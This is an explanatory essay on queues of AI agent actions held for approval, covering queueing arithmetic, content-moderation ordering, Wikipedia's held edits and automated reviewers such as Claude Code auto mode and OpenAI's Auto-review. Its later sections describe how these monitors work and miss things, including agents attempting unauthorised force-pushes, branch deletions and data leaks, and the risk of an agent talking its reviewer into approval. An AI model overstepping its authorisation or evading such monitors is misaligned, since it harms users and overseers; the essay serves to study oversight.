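# Queues of held AI agent actions and who clears them

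## How agent actions come to be held and why they pile up

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing records. Companies that use agents often build in an approval gate, the part of the system that allows, refuses or holds actions the agent proposes. A held action won't run unless a reviewer, usually a person, approves it. The backlog is the set of held actions still undecided at a given moment.

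Backlogs form because agents produce requests faster than people can check them. An agent can take seconds to propose an action that a person needs two minutes to assess, and a company can start ten more agents far more easily than it can hire another reviewer. Agents then have to wait, or people have to check faster and perhaps less well, or fewer actions get checked.

### One refund, from proposal to payment

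Suppose a shop runs a customer support agent, and a customer reports that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and decides on a refund. It can't move the money itself, so it produces a request to use a refund tool, with the order number and amount filled in. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.

The gate sits between that request and the payment system. The shop might have set it to allow refunds under $50, reject refunds on orders that don't exist, and hold everything else, including this request.

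OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), describes the next steps using a very similar case, an agent that cancels customers' orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the agent calls it, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and gives the shop's application a list of pending actions and a saved copy of the agent's state. The application approves or rejects each action, then resumes the same run from the saved state, and an approved cancellation goes through.

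If the decision takes a while, the application can store the state and resume later, so nothing has to keep running while it waits. Keeping an action on hold therefore takes almost no computing resources, and nothing in the software stops the list from growing.

OpenAI's sample code prints a notice that approval is required and then approves the action itself on the next line. The automatic approval is plainly a placeholder, since the toolkit pauses the action but the developer has to supply the reviewer. A developer who copied the code unchanged would have a gate that holds every cancellation for a few milliseconds and then approves it.

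Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its network, recommends showing the reviewer exactly what the action will do, including every detail the agent filled in. For the refund, this means at least the order and the amount, and a careful reviewer would also want the customer's message and any earlier refunds. The reviewer spends most of the two minutes reading this information. Cloudflare also gives a pattern for sensitive operations that need several approvers. This adds scrutiny, but if every refund needs two people, the same staff can clear about half as many.

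If the reviewer has gone home and no decision is made, a fail-closed system does not act, while a fail-open system does. Similarly, an electric lock that fails closed stays locked in a power cut, while one that fails open unlocks, so people can get out during a fire.

Risky actions are usually set to fail closed because a delay tends to do less harm than a wrong approval. In the refund example, a customer who gets $180 on Thursday instead of Tuesday is annoyed, but a shop that pays $180 to a fraudster probably won't get it back. Refusing every large refund would prevent fraud just as well, but it would also turn away all the honest customers. Holding a refund lets the shop decide later whether to pay it, though someone has to spend time reviewing it. The case for holding is weaker when waiting is itself harmful, as it would be for an agent trying to shut out an intruder.

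Some products hold many agent actions for approval. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic called that default purposefully conservative and acknowledged that it keeps developers from starting a large task and walking away.

### When nobody answers

A held action's expiry rule sets what happens if no decision comes in time. The system can refuse the action, allow it, hand it to someone else or keep waiting. Current products differ more on this than on anything else about the gate.

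According to LangChain, the company behind the agent-building framework LangGraph, the framework saves an agent's state and waits indefinitely until someone resumes it. The basic approval procedure in OpenAI's toolkit has no time limit either, and the state stays stored until the application retrieves it. OpenAI is stricter about cybersecurity work, where agents may be probing live systems. There it tells developers to fail closed, which means not letting the action proceed, if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

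AG-UI is a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces. Its *Interrupts* describes a different arrangement, in which the agent's run ends when it requests approval, so no process is left waiting for an answer. If an answer arrives, the application starts a new run that includes it. The application also determines whether an unanswered request still appears on anyone's list.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets teams require a person's approval before new software goes live. Under a long-standing limit, a release fails if no one approves it within 30 days.

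Cloudflare's durable approval gate can wait for months or years, but its guide advises developers to set a time limit and to escalate or reject the request when the limit passes. One sample sends a reminder if the request is still waiting after 4 hours and escalates it to a manager if it is still waiting after 24. Escalation only moves the request into the queue of a manager, whose hours are also limited.

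One line of code can determine whether a held action fails closed or fails open. In one Cloudflare sample, an expense claim waits up to seven days for an answer. If none comes, the program reports an error and stops, so the claim goes unpaid. (The error message mentions escalating to a manager, but nothing in that sample does so.) Another sample has the same time limit but doesn't check for a missing answer before processing the expense. If a timeout returns an empty answer, as the first sample implies, the second program would pay claims that nobody approved. Cloudflare is very unlikely to intend this, and the library may well halt the program first, but a developer would be wise to check.

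Apart from that possible slip, all of these defaults fail closed. The customer gets no money whether a refund waits forever or expires after seven days, but only expiry removes the refund from the backlog.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Whether a backlog grows depends on the arrival rate, which is the number of actions the gate holds per hour, and review capacity, which is the number reviewers can decide per hour with proper attention. Dividing the arrival rate by review capacity gives utilisation, the share of reviewers' time that the queue takes up. Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing. Less obviously, it can also become a serious problem when utilisation is slightly below 100%.

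Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, ties the length of a queue to the wait:

items in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

Little's law holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order reviewers take the items in. A manager who sees 12 pending refunds and knows that 24 arrive per hour can work out that each takes about half an hour to clear, on average.

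Predicting the wait from the workload alone takes a further assumption about how uneven the work is. The standard model for a single reviewer gives:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Here the time includes the review itself. The model assumes that items arrive at random and independently of one another, that review times vary widely (many short ones and a few long ones, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), that the reviewer never takes a break, and that arrivals stay below capacity. For a reviewer who can decide 30 refunds an hour, it gives the following:

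| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time per refund | Refunds in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 28.5 | 95% | 40 minutes | 19 |
| 36 | 120% | keeps rising | grows by 6 an hour |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 24 to 28.5 an hour, the average refund takes four times as long because the reviewer has less spare capacity. At 24 an hour, the reviewer has room for six extra refunds each hour and can clear a sudden burst of a dozen in about two hours. At 28.5, there is room for only one and a half, so the same burst takes eight hours to clear, and another has probably arrived by then.

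If every review took exactly two minutes, the averages would drop to 6 minutes at 24 arrivals an hour and 21 minutes at 28.5. Agents are likely to raise the averages, however, because their requests come in clumps. An agent working through a spreadsheet of returns could file forty refunds in a minute.

The assumption that reviewers work without breaks fails most badly. Agents that raise 24 refunds an hour all day produce 576, and a reviewer on an eight-hour shift clears 240. That leaves 336 undecided at the end of each day and 1,680 after five days, even though utilisation during the shift seemed a comfortable 80%. The shop needs three reviewers working consecutive eight-hour shifts to bring utilisation over the whole day to 80%.

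Suppose reviewers in the overloaded case, where 36 refunds arrive each hour against a capacity of 30, now work round the clock and take the oldest refund first. Without an expiry rule, the backlog grows indefinitely. With a seven-day limit, it levels off after about six weeks at roughly 6,000 refunds. Each refund then waits about a week, and one in six expires unreviewed. With a one-hour limit, the backlog levels off at about 36, and roughly one in six still expires unreviewed. The shortfall in capacity determines how many refunds go undecided, so a longer limit in a permanently overloaded queue mainly delays the answers customers get, though it may seem kinder to them.

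The formula also assumes that the backlog doesn't affect how fast new actions arrive, which isn't true for many agents. A coding agent that has stopped for an answer usually proposes nothing else until it gets one, so ten such agents can have at most ten held actions between them. If reviewers can't keep up, the result is idle agents rather than a long queue. The refund agent's queue can keep growing, because each new customer starts a new conversation however many refunds are already waiting.

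### How long agents wait in practice

The best available numbers come from a single company, Anthropic, which makes agents and uses them heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce and found that by August 2026, agents worked six hours in interactive sessions, the kind an employee directs, for every hour employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck on what the agents produce.

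In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that the study attributed 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions to agents waiting for human input. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes the figure a little more narrowly, as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends idle until a person answers.

The 80% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of time these sessions spent waiting for approval, because "input" covers any reply from the user. It includes time when an agent has finished its task and is waiting for someone to read the result, and presumably time when the user is away. How far the true share falls below 80% is unknown.

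An agent can be idle most of the time even if people respond quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, put the median work step in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. An agent that is idle 80% of the time waits four minutes for every minute it works, so with 45-second steps it would wait three minutes per step. The two numbers come from different groups of users, so this is only a rough illustration, but three minutes is not long for someone to notice a request, read it and reply. Much of the idleness may reflect how briefly agents work between stops. The longest steps are growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Longer steps mean fewer stops per hour of work, though each stop may leave the reviewer with more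 to read.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. Unlike a salaried employee's idle time, an agent's waiting matters to the extent that the delayed work is worth having sooner. For a good deal of office work, an hour's delay probably makes little difference.

Hochstein also went through the study's estimates of how long people would need to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43, which is already more than a normal working week. Engineering and research staff would need 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Approving risky actions requires less reading than this, since most output never reaches a gate. But holding everything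 the engineering and research agents write would be unworkable, because it would arrive more than ten times faster than people could read it, and rearranging shifts would not make up the difference.

Even with a shorter list, the reviewer would still have to work out what to look at first. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents raise every request with the same alarm, as if wanting a juice box opened were as urgent as bleeding from a cut finger. The formulas above use averages, so they don't account for differences in urgency. An average wait of ten minutes is fine for a minor request but may be far too long for an urgent one.

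Employees have responded partly by building more systems to manage their agents. According to Dominguez, the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% in the autumn of 2025 to 22% the following spring. This work includes writing agents' instructions, monitoring them and setting agents to review other agents. Some staff have an agent that sorts the requests from their other agents.

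A backlog shrinks only if reviewers decide more actions or the gate holds fewer, and people who build and study agents disagree about which to aim for. Some think people should keep clearing held actions, with the queue sorted and staffed much as content moderation teams run theirs. Others would give most of the decisions to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that approves or refuses what the agent proposes. A third group thinks the problem is the gate, which should hold far fewer actions so that people are asked only when their answer is likely to matter.

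## The view that people should clear held actions, with the queue managed as in content moderation

The main reason to have people clear held actions is that someone then answers for each decision. If the $180 refund goes to a fraudster, the shop can ask the employee who approved it what they saw, retrain them or give the job to someone else. Nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department. They considered whether a company could assess an agent as it would an apprentice, by building up a record of its work, and said the comparison fails on accountability.

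People also have information that the system lacks. An employee may remember that the courier dropped a pallet of coffee grinders on Monday, which would make forty similar claims look honest rather than suspicious. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design proposal for software built around agents, lists contextual judgment as one reason to involve a person, along with human authority and the need to clarify what the user wanted.

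A person can also refuse an action that nobody wrote a rule for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing before launch therefore misses some failures, and checking only the finished output misses others, so someone has to judge the agent's actions while it is running. Somebody had to think of the shop's $50 limit beforehand, but an employee can stop a refund because it looks odd.

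Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight depends on, and that most agent products make this worse by leaving users to approve a stream of requests with little help. They want developers and employers to protect reviewers' judgement. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and sometimes do the underlying work without AI. Employers would plant known errors to check that reviewers catch them, and would bar anyone from approving work they stand to benefit from.

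These proposals come mostly from research on aviation, automation and interface design, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on queues of agent actions. They would also reduce review capacity. The reviewer who can decide 30 refunds an hour when 24 arrive is at 80% utilisation. A ten-minute break each hour cuts capacity to 25, and if one refund in twenty is a planted error, fewer than 24 of those 25 are real. Utilisation rises to just over 100%, and the backlog grows. A shop that adopted these proposals would need more reviewers than it would calculate without counting breaks and planted errors.

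Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the duties by saying that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs and override or reverse them, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They object that such frameworks rarely consider whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

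Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. None of this binds high-risk systems yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

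### Slower agents or more reviewers

If people must clear every held action, a growing backlog means the company is running more agents than it can supervise. In Reid and colleagues' procedure, the company limits each reviewer's load to what one person can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load passes the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

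The framework gives no figure for the limit, and a sensible one would vary with the work. It suggests testing whether the current load is too high by having reviewers examine a sample of past actions with plenty of time, then comparing what they catch with what they catch under normal conditions. Reid and colleagues would also track the age of waiting requests, the time spent on each, and how often reviewers override the agent or spot a planted error. Approvals per hour go up when reviewers stop reading, so a company that watched only that number could easily mislead itself.

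Slowing agents down works well for some jobs. An agent going through a spreadsheet of forty returns can file ten requests an hour instead of forty in a minute, and probably nobody will mind. Slowing the shop's support agent helps much less, because its customers would wait in the chat window instead of the approval queue. To shorten their wait, the shop would have to pause another agent that uses the same reviewers or hire more of them.

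### What platforms review first

Social media companies have long had more material than their reviewers could read. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, which is 4 million posts per reviewer per month. An AI model therefore screens posts first, removing clear violations and sending ambiguous posts to people. There can still be far more ambiguous posts than people can review, so the order of the queue determines which ones are never reviewed.

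Platforms commonly judge their success by how many views violating posts receive, so a good ordering catches these posts before large audiences see them. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) describes three ordering rules from the industry. LinkedIn has put the posts most likely to break its rules first, but this places a near-certain violation with four viewers ahead of a probable one that is spreading fast. Meta has multiplied the probability of a violation by the views a post received in the latest period, which favours posts gaining views quickly. A third rule, studied in a simulator of Meta's review system, multiplies the probability by the views the post is predicted to receive from now on.

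Gocmen and colleagues use a small example to show how the two view-based rules can go wrong. One reviewer can check one post per period, and a post does no harm in the period when it is reviewed or afterwards. Each period, one Text post and one video arrive. The Text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods if left alone. The video is equally likely to be a BlueVideo or a RedVideo. Both do 3 units of harm in their first period, but a BlueVideo then does none, while a RedVideo goes viral and does 6 units in each of the next four. The platform can't tell the two kinds of video apart until the second period.

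A new video does more immediate harm than a new Text post (3 units versus 2) and more harm on average over its life (15 versus 10). Under both rules, the reviewer therefore checks every new video and never checks a Text post. Each period's Text post does its full 10 units of harm, and half the reviews go to BlueVideos that were about to become harmless.

The reviewer prevents more harm by letting each new video wait one period to see whether it becomes a RedVideo. If it does, the reviewer checks it then, and otherwise checks the new Text post. Every video now does 3 units of harm while it waits, and half the Text posts do their full 10, so the average harm is 8 units per period instead of 10.

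Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into an index, a score that puts the queue in order. They start by giving each review a price, γ, which represents what the reviewer's time could have achieved elsewhere. Suppose a post is in state *i*, meaning everything the platform currently knows about it, and will do harm c(*i*) in this period if left alone. The lowest cost the platform can expect from it is:

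V(*i*) = min{γ, c(*i*) + F(*i*)}

Here F(*i*) is the average of V over the states the post might move to next. The platform can pay γ for a review now, or accept this period's harm and face the same choice next period. (Mathematicians know this as a ski-rental problem, after the skier who must decide each day whether to rent or buy without knowing how long the season will last.) The index is the expected cost of leaving the post for now:

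index(*i*) = c(*i*) + F(*i*)

Reviewers take the post with the highest index. In the example, each review should be valued at 10, because a reviewer with no RedVideo to check can always prevent 10 units of harm by checking a new Text post.

| Post | Harm this period | Expected harm from now on | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedVideo in its second period | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| New Text post | 2 | 10 | 10 |
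| New video, colour unknown | 3 | 15 | 8 |

The new video drops to last place because the platform can avoid its worst outcome. The video has a 50% chance of becoming a RedVideo, but the platform could then review it for 10 instead of accepting 24 units of harm. Its index is therefore 3 plus half of 10, or 8. Gocmen and colleagues prove that in large, overloaded systems this ordering is very close to the best possible one.

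Real platforms can't calculate the index exactly, so the paper also gives a practical version:

index = probability of violation × (views in the latest period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

With a cap of zero this becomes Meta's rule, and with no cap it is almost the same as ranking by predicted remaining views. A cap in between stops items with a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue.

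Simulations of the new index used the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos. About 100 videos entered the queue in each of 500 periods, and reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of them. The index cut views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two view-based rules, or matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

The simulation used real view counts but assigned each video a random probability of breaking the rules, unrelated to its popularity. If violating posts spread differently from ordinary ones, the savings could be larger or smaller. The index kept its advantage when the researchers made the probabilities less accurate, though the gain was weaker on synthetic data resembling online ads. The savings have been shown only in simulation, and two of the four authors work at Meta, which sponsored the research.

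Even a 20% saving wouldn't clear an overloaded queue. At the highest capacity in the simulations, four-fifths of the videos still went unreviewed. Better ordering helps by making the unreviewed items less harmful on average, but a person still wouldn't decide each one.

### When a review is worth the wait

Platforms also have to decide which items enter the queue. According to Lykouris and Weng, they typically use two fixed thresholds on an AI model's estimate of harm. They remove posts above the upper threshold, leave up posts below the lower one, and send the rest to human reviewers. Because the thresholds don't change with the reviewers' workload, reviewers may have little to do on a quiet night while doubtful cases just outside the thresholds go unchecked, and on a busy day the queue overflows.

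Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that accounts for congestion. It sends an item to people only if the expected loss from deciding without them is greater than the loss from delaying other items. They estimate the loss from delay using the number of similar items already waiting.

The shop could apply this to refunds. Suppose a $180 refund has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and wrongly refusing an honest customer costs the shop $40 in lost business. Without a review, paying loses $18 on average and refusing loses $36. Paying is the better default, so a review that is always correct saves $18 on average. If the shop puts the cost of the added delay at $1.50 for each similar refund already waiting, it should send the new one to a person when fewer than 12 are waiting and otherwise pay without a review.

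A shop that insists on human approval for every large refund can't accept that last step, so it would have to refuse the refunds that nobody had time to review. Each review is then worth $36, because it saves honest customers from automatic refusal, and the shop should keep adding refunds to the queue until 24 are waiting. The shop never pays a large refund unchecked, but its queue is longer and it wrongly refuses some customers.

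Lykouris and Weng also found that sending everything to people can work badly. They measured the loss from several policies against a benchmark that plans ahead using the same reviewers. The loss from relying only on people, or only on AI, can grow at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation, while the loss under their rule grows no faster than the square root of that time. If posts circulate for a hundred times as long, the loss can grow a hundredfold under either of those policies, compared with tenfold under their rule. The model assumes that reviewers always recognise harm, so relying on people does badly purely because of congestion.

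Human decisions can also train the AI model that makes the first check. Lykouris and Weng's full method sends some posts to people mainly to improve later decisions, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. Approvals of agent actions could also be used for training, but only if reviewers have thought about the actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when developers treat hurried approvals as evidence of success, training may push agents towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

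### Posts do harm while they wait, but held actions don't

A post usually stays visible while it waits for review, so a harmful one keeps gaining viewers, whereas a held refund has no effect while it waits. Delay therefore has different consequences, so the shop can't simply copy a platform's rule for ordering the queue.

For a post, the expected loss from waiting is roughly the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the views it will get before review. For a held action, it is roughly the probability that the action is *harmless* multiplied by the loss the delay would cause. Suppose one refund is 90% likely to be fraudulent and another only 5%, and an honest customer would mind the delay equally in either case. A platform would review the more suspicious item first, but the shop should start with the less suspicious refund, because its expected loss from waiting is nine and a half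 times as high.

With this ordering, reviewers would mostly see requests that deserve approval, which could make them quicker to approve the rare bad one. The shop might mix in some suspicious requests to keep them alert, but a few honest customers would then wait longer.

Gocmen and colleagues' index still applies if the harm in the formula is the harm caused by delay. Most customers will happily wait a day for a refund, but a few will dispute the charge with their bank. The shop can't tell in advance which customers will do this, so they are like the videos of unknown colour. An overloaded reviewer can leave such refunds for a while and move them up if the customer complains.

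### Wikipedia's held edits

Wikipedia is a closer comparison, because some of its language editions hold edits before readers see them. Under Flagged Revisions, which the German edition adopted in 2008, a trusted volunteer must approve edits by newcomers and people without accounts. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Contributors can earn the right to skip the queue, which in the German edition takes at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

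Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each introduced the system. They counted the edits that readers could see before volunteers rejected them. The monthly count fell by 1.27 standard deviations, a large drop compared with each edition's normal variation. For edits by people without accounts, the group most affected, it fell by 1.78.

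The side effects seem to have been modest. People without accounts made fewer edits, but the total number of edits showed no clear drop, and newcomers were only slightly less likely to return. Because the editions varied so much, the study could have missed moderate effects. Volunteers also kept rejecting about the same share of edits, so there was little sign that having edits held taught contributors to make better ones.

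The delays varied enormously. Tran and colleagues reported that the German edition had 19,994 people with review rights and a median delay of two hours for edits by people without accounts. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median delay of more than 13 days. In a later study, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, collected figures on pages with edits still awaiting review:

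| Edition | Median wait so far | Average wait so far | Longest 5% have waited at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 10 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
| Bosnian | under 1 hour | 7 days | 64 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 62 days | 170 days |

The median can hide very long waits, as the Bosnian figures show. At least half the waiting pages had been there for less than an hour, but some had waited for months. One explanation from Wikipedia editors is that many volunteers skim the latest changes. An edit they pass over may then wait until someone interested in the subject happens to visit the page.

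A held edit can also delay other people's work. If a volunteer improves an article that has an unreviewed edit, readers don't see the improvement either, because it builds on text that nobody has approved. Some smaller editions couldn't keep up with the reviews, so they asked to show readers the newest version regardless, which removed the delay and nearly all of the protection. If agents build on one another's work, one unanswered request could similarly block everything that depends on it.

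Volunteers never fully agreed on what they were supposed to check. Some looked only for obvious vandalism, while others thought approval should mean the article was accurate. The choice greatly affects how much a volunteer can review, because spotting an obscenity takes seconds and checking an offline source can take an afternoon. A shop likewise has to decide what its employees should check before it can estimate how many refunds each can review in an hour.

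English Wikipedia concluded in 2009 that it didn't have enough volunteers to review edits to all its pages, and it now holds edits only on selected pages, mostly ones that vandals often target. In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, stopped new editions from adopting the system, partly because of technical problems, the staff time needed to maintain it, and a belief that it drove contributors away. A staff member interviewed by Tran and colleagues had asked coworkers for data supporting that belief, and nobody had any. When Hungarian Wikipedia temporarily switched the system off to see whether more contributors would stay, its administrators noticed no difference.

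Holding edits protected readers, and it caused little delay where there were enough reviewers. Unlike the Russian and Ukrainian editions of Wikipedia, which relied on volunteers, a company can hire reviewers and assign them to shifts.

### If agents multiply faster than reviewers

One objection to this view is that no company could hire reviewers fast enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. *Agent-Native Applications* adds that reviews can get worse when reviewers have too many requests or too little time to answer them.

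Defenders of human clearance can reply that a company controls how many agents it runs, whereas Facebook can't ask the public to post less. A shop, for example, can wait to start ten more agents until it has someone to check their work. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on how many sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts) can run at once and on how much computing they can use. They propose these ceilings to limit the damage when sub-agents keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, but a ceiling on the number of agents also limits how fast requests can arrive.

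A company could also cap the queue directly. Suppose it allows ten held actions at a time, and an agent must wait for a free place before proposing another. If reviewers clear 30 an hour, the average wait in the queue is at most 20 minutes, by Little's law. The list can't keep growing, so reviewers don't have to rush approvals to shorten it.

The cap doesn't add review capacity, so the remaining work waits outside the queue. Leaving coding agents idle may be reasonable to allow careful review, but in the overloaded refund queue six customers an hour would still need an answer.

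I think the reply is therefore right in principle but expensive in practice, and even its supporters would have people review only some actions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to specify what an agent may do without approval, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need human judgement. A company can treat reviewing the remaining actions as part of the cost of running the agent. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and can comfortably handle 24 requests an hour, an agent that raises six requests an hour adds $7.50 an hour in wages, and some agents won't be worth that.

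## The view that a second AI model should clear held actions

An automated reviewer would avoid most of that wage bill. It can decide in seconds, at any hour, and it doesn't get tired. A company that starts ten more agents can also run ten more copies of the reviewer, so utilisation needn't rise towards 100%.

Supporters compare the automated reviewer with how people tend to review in practice, which may not be carefully. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) make this case for Auto-review, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They argue that constant requests lead people to approve commands they don't understand or to switch the checks off. Many requests are mundane, such as connecting to a website or running a short script, and a person's attention is better kept for the few that the second model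 can't settle.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, that sent each pending action to a small AI model. The model approved about 90% of the actions as routine, and a person decided the sensitive ones. If the shop's refunds divided the same way, its reviewer would receive 2.4 an hour instead of 24, though each would probably take longer than two minutes to review.

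Zhou dropped the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code. Auto mode also has a second model review actions, but it usually blocks the actions that model flags instead of passing them to a person.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design, in which many actions never reach the automated reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, because doing so changes nothing. It honours narrow permissions the user has already given, such as one for a code formatter, but suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control.

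Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The reviewer first does a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Only the final instruction changes between the two checks, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first.

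The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security. It must also judge whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent might try to delete the copies on a shared server when the developer meant only the ones on a laptop. Auto mode should block the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.

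The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When its engineers included both, the reviewer was worse at spotting when the agent overstepped. When they supplied only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but refused things the user had plainly asked for.

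Under this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job number 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent then keeps working, but after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide.

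The details have changed since March. The reason for a refusal is now usually the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no written explanation, according to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026. An unattended run used to end when it reached the limit. Now the agent keeps working, though the refused action still doesn't run. An action is also blocked if the reviewer returns no verdict.

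When the reviewing model refuses an action and the agent continues working, most refused actions stay out of the backlog. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, which works in a similar way. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted workspace where the agent can act without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

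A person would need 24 hours to review 720 requests at two minutes each, but only six minutes to review three. The reduction depends on the work and on how much the sandbox allows, but even a much smaller one would clear most backlogs. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

An automated reviewer also makes false alarms less disruptive. An agent may wait for hours when a gate holds a harmless action for a person, but if the automated reviewer refuses the action, the agent usually loses one attempt and tries something else. The new approach might be worse, however, and the user might not notice, so Claude Code lists recently refused actions and lets the user approve one for another try.

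All this depends on the agent having another way to do the task. Programming tasks can often be done in several ways, but a $180 refund can't. The support agent could offer a replacement coffee grinder, but if the customer wants the money, somebody still has to decide whether to pay it. In the shop, an automated reviewer would shorten the queue mainly by approving refunds, as Zhou's prototype did with routine actions, while doubtful refunds would still wait for a person.

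### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the two checks on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 actions that Claude Code had proposed to Anthropic employees in ordinary work. The second contained 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

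| Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can only clear actions that the first one flagged, so it removes false alarms but also lets some harmful actions through. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The first check alone would refuse about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones on average. Both checks together would refuse about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 harmful ones. Anthropic is accepting roughly one more harmful action to avoid about 800 needless refusals. That trade seems fair if the extra harmful action overwrites some code, but terrible if it deletes a customer database.

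The 17% is also imprecise. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set was small because Anthropic needed real sessions in which an agent had tried something dangerous and somebody had either refused the action at the time or flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The reviewer correctly identifies the force-push but treats the request as consent to it, even though tidying a proposal doesn't require erasing anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the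 new action.

Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Its rules on consent are now quite strict, at least on paper, because the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous to clear a block. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch.

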